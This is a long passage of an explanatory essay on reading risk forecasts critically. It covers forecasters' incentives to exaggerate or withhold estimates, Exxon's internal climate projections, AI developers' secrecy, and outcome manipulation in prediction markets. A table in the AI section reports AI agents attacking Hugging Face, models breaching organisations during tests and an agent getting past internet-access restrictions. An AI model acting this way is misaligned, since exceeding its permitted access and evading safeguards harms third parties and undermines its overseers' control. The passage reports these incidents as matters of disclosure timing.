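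The same thing happens with probabilities. Imagine 1,000 dams, of which 900 have a 1% chance of failing and 100 have a 20% chance, and an engineer who knows which are which. On average 29 dams will fail, nine of the safer ones and 20 of the others. Anyone who reviews only those 29 failures will find that the engineer had given them an average chance of just 14%. A colleague who says 90% about every dam will look far better, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.01 on the failed dams against the engineer's 0.75. Over all 1,000 dams, the engineer does far better, scoring 0.025 against the colleague's 0.79.

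Tichy's solution is to group cases by forecast and then check what happened. Of the 100 dams that the engineer put at 20%, about 20 failed, as he had forecast. Of the 1,000 that his colleague put at 90%, only 29 failed. Grouping by outcome misleads people even when no disaster has occurred. Tichy gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts how many of each item it will sell. For every item that sold none, the forecast was too high, because nobody can forecast fewer than zero sales, so the manager can't use those items to judge whether the forecasts were good.

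To group cases by forecast, an investigator needs all the forecasts, including the forgotten ones. If an engineer offers the ministry his services because he predicted the last dam failure, the ministry should ask for a list of every other dam he has warned about. If he warned about three dams and one failed, he may know something valuable, but one failure out of 300 warnings is very little evidence that he does.

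### Being right early

Suppose an engineer says that a dam will fail within ten years. A failure next month would prove him right, but he can't be proved wrong until the ten years are over. If he values early credit more than later credit, he has a reason to overstate the danger. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) calculated the size of this overstatement in *Time preference effects in forecasting*.

Take a shorter question, whether the dam will fail within two years. The engineer believes that the chance is p, which includes a chance e that it fails in the first year. He receives his Brier score as soon as anyone can tell the answer: after one year if the dam fails in the first year, and after two years otherwise. He cares 1 + r times as much about a score that arrives after one year, where r is his discount rate. If he reports a probability G, his expected score, weighted by how much he cares about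 it, is

e × (1 + r) × (1 − G)² + (p − e) × (1 − G)² + (1 − p) × G².

The terms for early failure, late failure and no failure appear in that order. Adding the two failure terms together gives

(p + er) × (1 − G)² + (1 − p) × G².

A lower score is better, and this expression is lowest where (p + er) × (1 − G) = (1 − p) × G. Solving for G gives Hoga and Lehmann's formula:

G = (p + er) ÷ (1 + er).

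If p is 0.5, e is 0.2 and r is 0.5, his best report is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.545. He reports what he believes only if r is zero, meaning he does not mind waiting, or if e is zero, meaning the dam cannot fail early.

Switching to another proper scoring rule does not help when a forecaster cares more about his score in one outcome than in another. This preference affects his best report in the same way as believing that outcome to be more likely, so under any proper rule he does best by reporting an inflated probability for it.

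The effect grows with the length of the wait. Suppose the question runs for ten years, the dam is equally likely to fail in any of them, and the engineer discounts later scores by 10% a year. If he believes the chance of failure is 2%, he does best to report a little over 3%, and if he believes it is 20%, about 28%.

The direction of the bias depends on which answer can come early. If the ministry asks whether the dam will still be standing in ten years, only "no" can come early, so the engineer does best by reporting too low a probability, which again overstates the danger. Some questions can be settled early either way. For example, a candidate to succeed a company's head may get the job at any time, but may also die or go to prison first. For such questions, Hoga and Lehmann's argument gives no general direction for the bias.

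Forecasts of dates shift in the same way. Suppose an event is certain to happen within 20 years and is equally likely at any moment, so an honest forecaster gives it a 50% chance within ten years. Under a score that adds up the Brier scores for every possible date, a forecaster with a discount rate of 5% a year does best by reporting 62% instead. The median date of the forecast moves from ten years away to about seven and a half.

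Some platforms made the problem much worse by the way they averaged scores. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days that a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question that runs for a year, about an event that has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time and no chance of happening after that. If the event happens, the question closes and the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it does not, they make up only two weeks out of 52. The best report for the first two weeks is therefore

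0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74.

A patient forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening maximizes their expected score by reporting 74%. Sempere and Lawsen add that if the event can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, a forecaster who believes it has a 1% chance should report 99.86%. Their own formula gives about 88%, which is still absurdly high. They saw a similar pattern in forecasts about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, which seemed too high at the start, but one question is weak evidence.

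Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during the US government tournament that established its reputation, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Its superforecasters' private platform uses a proper scoring rule, so the flaw does not necessarily affect a superforecaster's forecast.

At least one forecaster has admitted to thinking this way. He was in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell and was predicting whether the American government would sue certain technology companies within four years. He wrote that he would get many points if it did, and that if it did not, the answer would come so late that he probably "wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

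### Testing for impatience on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in the records of Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question's answer becomes clear. They sorted the platform's yes-or-no questions by hand and found 775 whose answer would come on a fixed date, as with an election, and 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as Ukraine cutting the land route between Russia and Crimea before 2024. They then compared the forecasts of 202 people who had answered at least 40 questions of each kind.

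If people are impatient for points, their forecasts should be too high for the open-date events but not for the fixed-date ones. Hoga and Lehmann found roughly this pattern. When these forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if it had a fixed date, but only 17.1% of the time if it had an open date.

The two kinds of question also covered different subjects. About a quarter of the forecasts with fixed dates were about elections, compared with 3% of those with open dates. Hoga and Lehmann therefore weighted the forecasts so that the subjects matched, and compared each person's forecasts on one kind of question with their forecasts on the other. The gap remained. For events that happen 30% of the time, their model gives an average forecast of 32.9% if the date is fixed and 36.4% if it is open.

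This is good evidence that people overestimate events that could happen at any time, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason. As Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge, a cognitive bias that affects such events would produce the same pattern. For example, people may sincerely overestimate how soon things change.

Hoga and Lehmann argue against this explanation using 197 questions that could only end early with a "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, since a team can be eliminated at any stage but can win only in the final. Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low, as expected if forecasters were impatient, although the pattern was less clear and most of the questions were about competitions. Hoga and Lehmann think it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse direction like this. But someone who sincerely overestimates the chance of an early exit must also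 underestimate the chance of winning. The reversal therefore counts against a general tendency to say "yes", but it does not distinguish impatience from a sincere belief that things will change soon.

Impatience also explains the sizes of the gaps poorly. To move a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4%, early points would have to be worth about 17% more than points that come at the deadline. Half of the forecasts covered less than 118 days, so this already implies steep discounting, though perhaps it is not steep for points on a website. For events that happen 70% of the time, the model gives forecasts of about 70% and 79%, and early points would have to be worth about 60% more. Steady impatience should not vary so much between questions. Hoga and Lehmann fitted straight lines to the data, which may account for some of the difference. But they also observe that open-date events never happened more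 than 90% of the time, however high the forecast. To turn a belief of 90% into a forecast of 99%, early points would have to be worth 11 times as much as late ones. Impatience may well contribute to the bias, but something else probably does too.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving two groups the same open-date questions and paying one group as soon as each event happened and the other only at the deadline. Impatience would raise only the first group's forecasts, whereas a sincere bias would raise both. (If impatience is the cause, paying everyone at the deadline also removes it, at the price of a longer wait.)

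The bias did fairly little harm on Metaculus, adding about 0.009 to the average Brier score. Forecasting 50% every time would give a score of 0.25. Hoga and Lehmann expect impatience to distort long-range forecasts more, as their formula implies, but the study could not include most of Metaculus's long-range questions because they had no answer yet. They also warn against assuming that the effect is the same size in other settings. A reader of a forecast of war within 30 years should therefore ask what its author would gain if the war came next year, but has no good basis for subtracting a fixed amount from the forecast.

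### Unequal blame for misses and false alarms

Patient forecasters can also have a reason to exaggerate if people blame them more for missing a disaster than for a false alarm. Suppose that a forecaster minds an error M times as much when the event happens as when it does not. By the same reasoning as before, the best report for someone who believes p is

G = Mp ÷ (Mp + 1 − p).

A commercial weather broadcaster might face this problem every day. Viewers who get soaked after a forecast of dry weather are likely to be angrier than viewers who carry an umbrella for nothing. If the broadcaster minds the first error five times as much as the second and believes the chance of rain is 5%, the best figure to announce is about 21%. If viewers kept a record of 100 days with a 21% forecast, the exaggeration would be obvious, because it would rain on only about five of them. Anyone who knew about the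 exaggeration could then read "21%" as 5%.

There is no such record for the dam. An engineer who believes 2% would report 20%, the council's figure, if he minded a missed failure about 12 times as much as a false alarm. That seems quite possible for someone who would have to face the families of the dead. Fear of blame could therefore explain the whole difference between the owner's figure and the council's, even if their engineers privately agreed. Impatience could not plausibly explain it, because a discount rate of 10% a year makes a failure within the ten years count only about 1.6 times as much as survival to the end.

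Blame can also push a forecast down. A forecaster who has already caused one needless evacuation may fear another false alarm more than a missed disaster. If she minds a false alarm five times as much as a miss and believes the chance of disaster is 20%, the report that serves her best is just under 5%. The ministry should therefore ask what happened to the last forecaster who raised a false alarm and to the last one who missed a disaster.

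Hoga and Lehmann argue that a cautious decision does not need a biased forecast, although people sometimes defend exaggerated warnings as erring on the side of caution. Suppose a dam failure would cost £1 billion and repairs that remove the risk would cost £10 million. An honest 2% chance of failure is enough to justify the repairs, because the expected loss is £20 million. If the engineer raises his figure to be safe and the ministry then adds its own safety margin, they allow for the same danger twice and may take money from a dam that needs it more. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that experts overstate risks mainly to protect themselves, because an unexpected failure harms their reputations more than an excessive warning does, but they do not test this explanation.

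Forecasters can be blamed severely for missing a disaster, as the manslaughter convictions of the L'Aquila seismologists showed. Their later acquittal may have reassured their colleagues only partly, since years of prosecution are a heavy penalty even when they end in acquittal. The trial began two years after the earthquake, so it cannot have influenced what the seismologists said beforehand. It also does not show that Italian forecasters became more alarmist afterwards. Testing that would require comparing the probabilities they stated before and after the verdict with the earthquakes that followed, and large earthquakes are too rare to give a quick answer.

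Besides exaggerating, a forecaster can protect himself by withholding his estimate. After the verdict, the BBC ran the headline "L'Aquila ruling: Should scientists stop giving advice?" An engineer who fears prison if he gives a dam a 2% chance of failing and it fails, and ridicule if he says 20% and it stands, may decide that it is safest to give the ministry no figure.

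## Looking for forecasts that were withheld

When an engineer doesn't give the ministry an estimate of the chance that a dam will fail, the ministry has to work out why. He may never have made an estimate, or he may have one that his employer would rather nobody saw. How much the ministry can infer about a hidden estimate ranges from very little to almost its exact value.

### Why silence can mean the worst case

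*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does. The salesman can withhold evidence but cannot misstate it, because the buyer can check whatever the salesman shows. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Suppose a chemical firm has estimated the chance of a disastrous leak at its plant and wants outsiders to think the risk is low. The outsiders know the estimate exists and could check it if the firm published it. They think it is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 20%.

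If the firm stayed silent whatever its estimate, outsiders would assume the average, 8.7%. A firm with an estimate of 1% would therefore publish it. Silence could then mean only 5% or 20%, which average 12.5%, so a firm with an estimate of 5% would publish as well. Only a firm with an estimate of 20% would stay silent, so outsiders should read silence as 20%.

Milgrom's proof covers any number of possible values. A salesman can always show all his evidence, so the buyer's impression is never lower than the evidence supports. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so if his impression is never too low, it is never too high either.

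The "worst case" is whatever the silent party would least like others to believe. For the dam's owner, that is a high chance of failure. If the council wanted repair money and withheld its engineer's report, the ministry should suspect that the report gave a low chance. If nobody can tell whether the council would prefer a high or low figure, its silence is hard to interpret.

### When the argument fails

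The argument depends heavily on outsiders knowing that an estimate exists. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real buyers can seldom do. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when publishing it would not reduce the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders do not know whether the managers have a forecast.

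Now suppose there is an even chance that the chemical firm never made an estimate, and that a firm without one cannot prove it. Out of 12 such firms, we would expect six to have no estimate, two to have 1%, two to have 5% and two to have 20%. The four firms with low estimates publish them. The other eight say nothing. Six of these have an average risk of 8.7%, and two are hiding 20%, so the average risk among silent firms is

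(6 × 8.67 + 2 × 20) ÷ 8 = 11.5%.

When a firm publishes no estimate, outsiders should put the probability of the event at 11.5%. This is consistent with what the firms do, because if outsiders assume 11.5%, a firm with an estimate of 5% gains by publishing it and a firm with an estimate of 20% gains by hiding it. The correct figure depends on how likely the firm is to have an estimate.

| Chance that an estimate exists | How to read silence |
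|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 17.2% |
| 100% | 20% |

Outsiders who interpret silence this way are right on average but misjudge individual firms. They underestimate the risk at a firm that is hiding an estimate of 20%, and they assign a firm that never made an estimate a higher risk than the 8.7% they would assign if it could prove it had no estimate to hide.

Publishing can also harm a firm, for example by revealing trade secrets or inviting lawsuits. Suppose everyone knows that the estimate exists, but publishing it would hurt the firm as much as a rise of 16 percentage points in the risk that people perceive. A firm with an estimate of 5% would stay silent even if outsiders then assumed 20%, because publishing would lower the perceived risk by only 15 points. If that firm stays silent, outsiders would assume an average of at most 12.5% for silent firms, so a firm with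 an estimate of 1% would gain at most 11.5 points by publishing. All three kinds of firm therefore stay silent, and outsiders learn nothing.

A party with a lot of evidence can also mislead people who have time to look at only some of it. Milgrom showed that a salesman who can present only a few facts will choose the most favourable ones, and that the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst of those presented. For example, the five engineers put the chance of the dam failing at 2%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. If the owner commissioned all five reports and the ministry can read only two, the owner will send the 2% and 10% estimates, which average 6%, while all five average about 15%. The ministry should assume that the other three estimates are at least 10%, but it can do so only if it knows they exist.

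Finally, people may not be suspicious enough when information is missing. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were too trusting about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. How much the informed participants withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were correct.

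If people in the example were equally trusting, they would stay at 8.7% after hearing nothing, and a firm with an estimate of 20% would have even more reason to hide it. Forecasts of a single catastrophe also lack repeated feedback.

### Exxon's climate projections

Outsiders can seldom compare a company's public statements with its internal forecasts. Exxon, the oil company now called ExxonMobil, is an exception. In 2015 journalists uncovered documents showing that its scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977.

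Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for projections of global temperature and found 16, spread across seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four projections from other researchers.

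The researchers converted the old graphs into numbers and compared each projection with the temperatures recorded from its publication up to 2019, or up to the projection's last year if that came earlier. They compared warming per decade, and also warming relative to the change in the factors that drive it, mainly carbon dioxide. The second comparison kept a good climate model from failing merely because someone had guessed future emissions wrongly. A projection passed if it matched the observations within the statistical uncertainty.

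| Test | Passed, counting every projection | Passed, counting each graph or table once |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming relative to its causes | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The widely reported statement that 63% to 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate is based on these results. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

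Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than the no-change forecast scores below zero. For warming per decade, Exxon's projections averaged 67% and the academic and government projections averaged 69%. The projections that the climate scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

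Seven of the 16 projections came from a single model that Exxon scientists and academics used in 1985, so the 16 are not independent successes. Projections with wide error bars also pass the accuracy tests more easily. But the agreement with the academic projections is fairly strong evidence that Exxon's scientists understood the subject about as well as anyone did.

The company's public statements were very different. According to Supran and colleagues, a 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013.

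The company's own scientists had not found the uncertainty so great. Their projections had an uncertainty of about 21%, compared with 16% for academic projections, and they never suggested that human-caused warming might not occur. Between 1979 and 1985 they also estimated when it would first be detectable, and their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect. In 2004 ExxonMobil still said that uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role.

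ExxonMobil rejects the study's conclusions. Its spokesperson, Todd Spitler, told Axios that some people had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign (*Exxon's climate research accurately projected global warming, study finds*, 2023). He also said that the company's research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 publicly available peer-reviewed publications, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*. He said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists.

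The reply somewhat weakens the claim that Exxon hid a forecast. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and one of them contained the projection with the highest skill score, 99%. Anyone could also have found similar figures in academic work. The public mainly lacked the knowledge that Exxon's own scientists were giving its management the same figures. Knowing this would have helped people judge the chief executive's doubts, and publishing technical papers does not explain why he expressed them.

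The memos record what scientists told managers, but Raymond may have sincerely doubted it, so the contrast does not prove that he was lying. NASA's managers may likewise have sincerely believed their figures before the loss of Challenger. Ed Garvey, who worked on Exxon's climate research in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that the company never tried to steer his team's work. He said the scientists were good but the board was not listening.

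Supran and Oreskes have stakes too. They have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns to sell shares in companies that deny climate change. A law firm that represents several of the claimants paid Oreskes for three and a half hours of consulting in 2017, although according to the study, the firm played no part in the research. These interests are a good reason to check the calculations, and other researchers can do so using the original graphs and temperature records.

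The study covered every publicly available internal document on the subject that its researchers could find, including those that ExxonMobil had released itself. Journalists may have obtained only the most damaging memos, but the company would have a strong reason to publish any old memo that projected no warming. It has not published one, which is some evidence that none exists.

Courts have not treated the contrast as proof of fraud. According to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, Exxon won a 2019 New York case alleging it had misled people about climate change. The case concerned what Exxon had told investors, so the verdict did not settle whether it had misled the wider public.

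### AI developers and their employees

Companies that develop advanced AI publish many forecasts, but outsiders also want to know what employees of these companies have privately estimated or observed. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred anyone who signed it from mentioning it. OpenAI then said it would drop these terms, and it released former employees from them.

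In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to abandon agreements that bar criticism of the company over risk-related concerns, let employees raise them anonymously, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

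A secret agreement of this kind makes silence misleading. Suppose 50 people leave a company, 20 of them are worried about its products, and only two of those 20 refuse to sign. The public hears two warnings and may conclude that the other 48 had no concerns. If the company later releases everyone from the agreement, the number of warnings could rise to 20 even though nobody has become more worried. An increase in warnings from former employees since 2024 may therefore partly reflect greater freedom to speak.

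The law changed in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from preventing employees responsible for managing safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or punishing them for doing so. It does not give these employees a general right to tell the press. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

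The same Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may still hear nothing. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators "without undue delay".

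California's law also requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Milgrom's argument fits this case more closely, because everyone then knows that an assessment exists. But the law does not require the assessment to contain a probability, so a developer that doesn't publish a probability may not have estimated one.

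Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long companies take to disclose what they have found.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | July 11–13 | Hugging Face by July 16, OpenAI on July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 |
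| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | In tests dating back to April | Unclear | July 30 |
| An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 |

The dates for the first incident come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune, those for the second from Anadolu Agency, and those for the third from the Press Trust of India. OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face attack 37 days after tracing the attack to its own agents. But a thorough investigation takes time, and a company can acknowledge an incident long before it publishes a full report.

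Anthropic disclosed the breaches three to four months after the earliest tests involved, but the delay should be measured from the day the company discovered them. It disclosed them quickly if it found them in late July, but not if it found them in April. The table also leaves out incidents that companies never disclosed, so it can't show how long a typical delay is.

### Honest reasons for silence

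Some estimates contain information that could help someone cause the disaster. An engineer who calculates how a dam might fail may also have worked out where to put explosives, and a software company may need time to repair a fault before criminals learn of it. A warning can also do harm by causing panic. If a bank's regulator published a 20% chance that the bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

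Forecasters may also have a good reason to withhold a forecast if their work is unfinished. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, overestimated later warming. Its skill score was −22% on warming per decade and −49% on the other test, so it did worse than a forecast of no change on both. Waiting for a better model before publishing would have spared the public a bad forecast.

Silence is less informative when firms can have honest reasons for not publishing, because those reasons can also keep a reassuring estimate private. Suppose everyone knows that the chemical firm has an estimate, but there is an even chance that security rules forbid it to publish any figure. Half of all firms must then stay silent whatever their estimate, and their average risk is 8.7%. Of the firms free to publish, only those with an estimate of 20% stay silent. Outsiders should again put a silent firm's risk at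 11.5%.

The ministry can test the owner's stated reason for secrecy by asking whether it would also have prevented the owner from publishing good news. If the owner published a reassuring study of the dam last year but now says this year's must stay secret for security, the ministry should be suspicious. It can also ask to see the figure in confidence, since fear of terrorists or of panic may justify keeping an estimate from the newspapers but seldom from the official responsible for the dam.

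### Finding out what exists

The simplest check is to ask the firm whether anyone has estimated the chance of failure. In the example where an estimate is as likely to exist as not, a truthful "yes" from a firm that still refuses to publish should raise the reader's figure from 11.5% to 20%, and a truthful "no" should lower it to 8.7%. A firm that is willing to stay silent may be less willing to lie, because a lie can cause it serious trouble if the estimate later becomes public. If firms do not lie, a refusal to answer should also raise the figure to 20%, since a firm with no estimate would gain by saying so. This does not apply to a firm whose policy is to refuse all such questions.

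The question should be broad enough to cover estimates that go by another name. The owner may have no document called a "forecast of failure" but may have given its insurer a figure for expected losses, or its board a list of risks ranked from one to five. The ministry should also ask when each estimate was made, because one that predates the latest seepage readings may be out of date.

The ministry should then ask who decides whether an estimate becomes public. If the engineer's contract lets him publish without the owner's approval, his silence probably reflects his own judgment. If the owner can veto publication, the published reports may be the most reassuring of several, and the ministry needs to know how many the owner commissioned. The ministry should ask to see the contract itself, because the engineer may not be allowed to describe it.

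Former employees can often say whether an estimate existed, even if they never saw the figure. The ministry should find out when and why they left, and whether they have signed anything that limits what they can say. Someone the owner dismissed may exaggerate, and someone who hopes to work for the owner again may play things down. Garvey's account of Exxon is fairly persuasive because he left when his project ended, and he praised the company's research as well as criticising its board. But he was there for only a few years, so he has little first-hand knowledge of what executives believed in the 1990s.

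Documents disclosed in court can be better evidence than memories, because people wrote them before the dispute began. But each side's lawyers quote the passages that help their case, so an investigator should read the whole document and look for others that contradict it. Supran and colleagues reduced this problem by including every projection they could find, even the poor one from 1977.

Such evidence also tends to come out late. The public first saw the Exxon memos in 2015, 38 years after the earliest was written. A dam owner that has seen other companies lose lawsuits over old memos may tell its engineers not to put their estimates in writing. The ministry should therefore also ask the engineers what they have said in meetings and whether anyone told them to stop a calculation.

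## Checking whether forecasters or bettors can change the outcome

A contractor who bets that the dam will fail can make his forecast come true by leaving its spillway blocked, so he has no need to distort the forecast or keep it secret. The ministry therefore has to ask who could cause or prevent the failure. For some events, it also has to ask who will decide whether they have happened.

### When a bet pays for harm

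Suppose that someone will receive a sum W if an event happens, and can raise its probability by d at a cost c. Acting raises the expected payment by W × d, so a person who cares only about money gains by acting when

W × d > c.

Suppose the contractor will collect £100,000 if the dam fails this year, and leaving the spillway blocked raises the chance of failure from 2% to 12%. Then d is 0.10, and the blockage is worth £10,000 to him. His costs include the risk of punishment, which alone comes to £25,000 if he sees a 5% chance of being caught and would pay £500,000 to avoid the penalty. He therefore gains more by clearing the spillway. If he stood to collect £300,000, the blockage would be worth £30,000, and he would gain by leaving it in place.

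The condition leaves out what he paid for the bet, because he has spent that money whatever he does next. But his stake limits how large W can be. If a contract that pays £1 on failure costs 2p, he can stake £2,000 to win £100,000 if the dam fails. Someone who wanted to win £100,000 if the dam stood would have to stake £98,000. The same stake therefore creates 49 times as large an incentive to wreck the dam as to look after it. For rare disasters, limiting what each person can win protects the dam much better than limiting what each can stake.

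W can come from insurance instead of a bet. An owner who has insured the dam for more than it is worth is in the same position as the contractor.

### Markets whose traders affect the result

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Readers usually take a price of 20p for a £1 contract to mean a 20% chance.

In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) model a company that runs a market where its employees can bet on whether a project will finish on time. Employees then have a reason to help or hinder the project, depending on how they bet. The two sides waste some of their effort counteracting each other.

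The two efforts usually don't cancel out exactly. In the model, the same effort always multiplies the odds by the same amount, which changes a probability near 50% more than one near zero. An effort that raises a 50% chance to 55% raises a 10% chance only to about 12%. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose belief is closer to 50% therefore pushes harder. When the price is below 50p, that is the trader who has bet on the event, so their combined efforts make an unlikely event somewhat more likely. This result may not apply to an event such as a dam failure, because the model assumes that pushing is equally difficult and risky in both directions, whereas repairing a dam is legal and sabotaging one is a crime.

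Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for this kind of manipulation on Polymarket, a large prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over five minutes. Someone who holds the contract can try to lift the price above its starting level by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds.

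After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. Part of the resulting price movement then reversed, which suggests that the traders were not responding to real news. The jump was almost four times as large when the contract stood near 50 cents, where a small push is most likely to change the result. Dai and colleagues also examined the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading. When the late trading in these periods ran against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Heavy trading would produce some difference whatever its motive, because it moves prices.

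In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last minute, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The late surge largely disappeared. This is good evidence that traders had been pushing the price to win their bets, because the change reduced d without affecting the ordinary reasons for trading Bitcoin.

The evidence against particular traders is weaker. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods, but they chose these accounts by their profits and could not observe anyone's intentions. A similar group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and only $8,000 in the 79 days after. Accounts chosen for their past winnings would tend to do worse later even if they had just been lucky.

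Traders who control the result may also cooperate, which can leave the price with almost no information. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, model two people who can each trade and then vote. The contract pays according to the share of votes in favour, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. In one version, the price starts at 0.5 and the market pays each trader for reducing the squared gap between the price and the result.

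Suppose the first trader moves the price to 0.75, which gives her a reason to vote yes. The second trader can move it to 1 and also vote yes, which earns him 0.25², or 0.0625. He earns the same if he moves it back to 0.5 and votes no. If she had moved the price above 0.75, he would have earned more by voting against her, so 0.75 is the highest price at which he will cooperate. If she expects him to trade, she therefore chooses 0.75 when she thinks he leans towards yes, and 0.25 when she thinks he leans towards no. An observer learns little else about what either trader knows. In one of the examples, she chooses these prices even if there is only a 5% chance that he will trade.

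Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied payment rules that never reward a forecaster for causing harm. They call these rules principal-aligned, where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Such rules can still reward helpful acts, and *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of working to speed up a software release.

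Suppose a ministry pays an engineer £1,000 times (1 minus his Brier score) for forecasting whether a dam will fail. If he honestly forecasts a 2% chance of failure, he can expect about £980. If he could make the failure certain and forecast 100%, he would receive the full £1,000, so he would gain about £20 by destroying the dam. The ministry can remove this incentive by adding a £1,000 bonus if the dam stands. The bonus does not depend on his forecast, so he still does best by reporting what he believes. His expected pay is now about £1,960 if the chance of failure is 2% and £1,000 if failure is certain, and anything that makes failure more likely reduces it.

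Principal-aligned mechanisms can be expensive when there are many forecasters. An ordinary market can pay 100 traders little more in total than it would pay one, because it rewards each only for improving on the previous price. But if any of them could block the spillway, each may need a separate bonus. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the cost of a principal-aligned mechanism relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. The ministry may find it cheaper to exclude people with access to the dam from the market, but it would then lose the forecasts of those who know the dam best.

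### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing to open the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it that July as a scheme for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

Critics feared that terrorists could profit from their own attacks or use false bets to draw attention away from their real targets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation could provide "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". Defenders replied that the critics had misunderstood the plan. Chakraborty and Das write that the media caricatured the market as "terrorism futures". *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) points out that the market would not have let people bet on where or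 when terrorists would strike, citing the economist Robin Hanson, who helped design it.

The fear of paying terrorists was probably exaggerated, because the designers planned to keep the stakes small. If an attack costs $50,000, nobody will carry it out to win a few hundred dollars. Stiglitz's objection is harder to answer, because a group that wanted to mislead the Pentagon would risk only the money it bet. Hanson and others have argued that a manipulator's bad bets attract better-informed traders, who profit by correcting the price and may leave it more accurate than before. But this works only if someone is better informed, and the plotters may be the only people who know about a secret plot. Because the market never opened, nobody knows whether the manipulation or the correction would have had the larger effect.

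The defence based on small stakes does not apply to some of today's markets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that PredictIt limited each trader to about $3,500 per market, while Kalshi, a newer exchange, announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million.

### Forecasts that change the event

A forecaster can sometimes change an event just by publishing a forecast. Suppose a bank has a 15% chance of failing this month if a famous analyst forecasts 0%. For every ten percentage points she adds to her forecast, enough frightened depositors withdraw their money to raise the chance of failure by eight points. Her forecast is accurate only if she says 75%, because that forecast produces a 75% chance of failure.

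| Her forecast | Chance of failure after depositors read it | Her expected Brier score (lower is better) |
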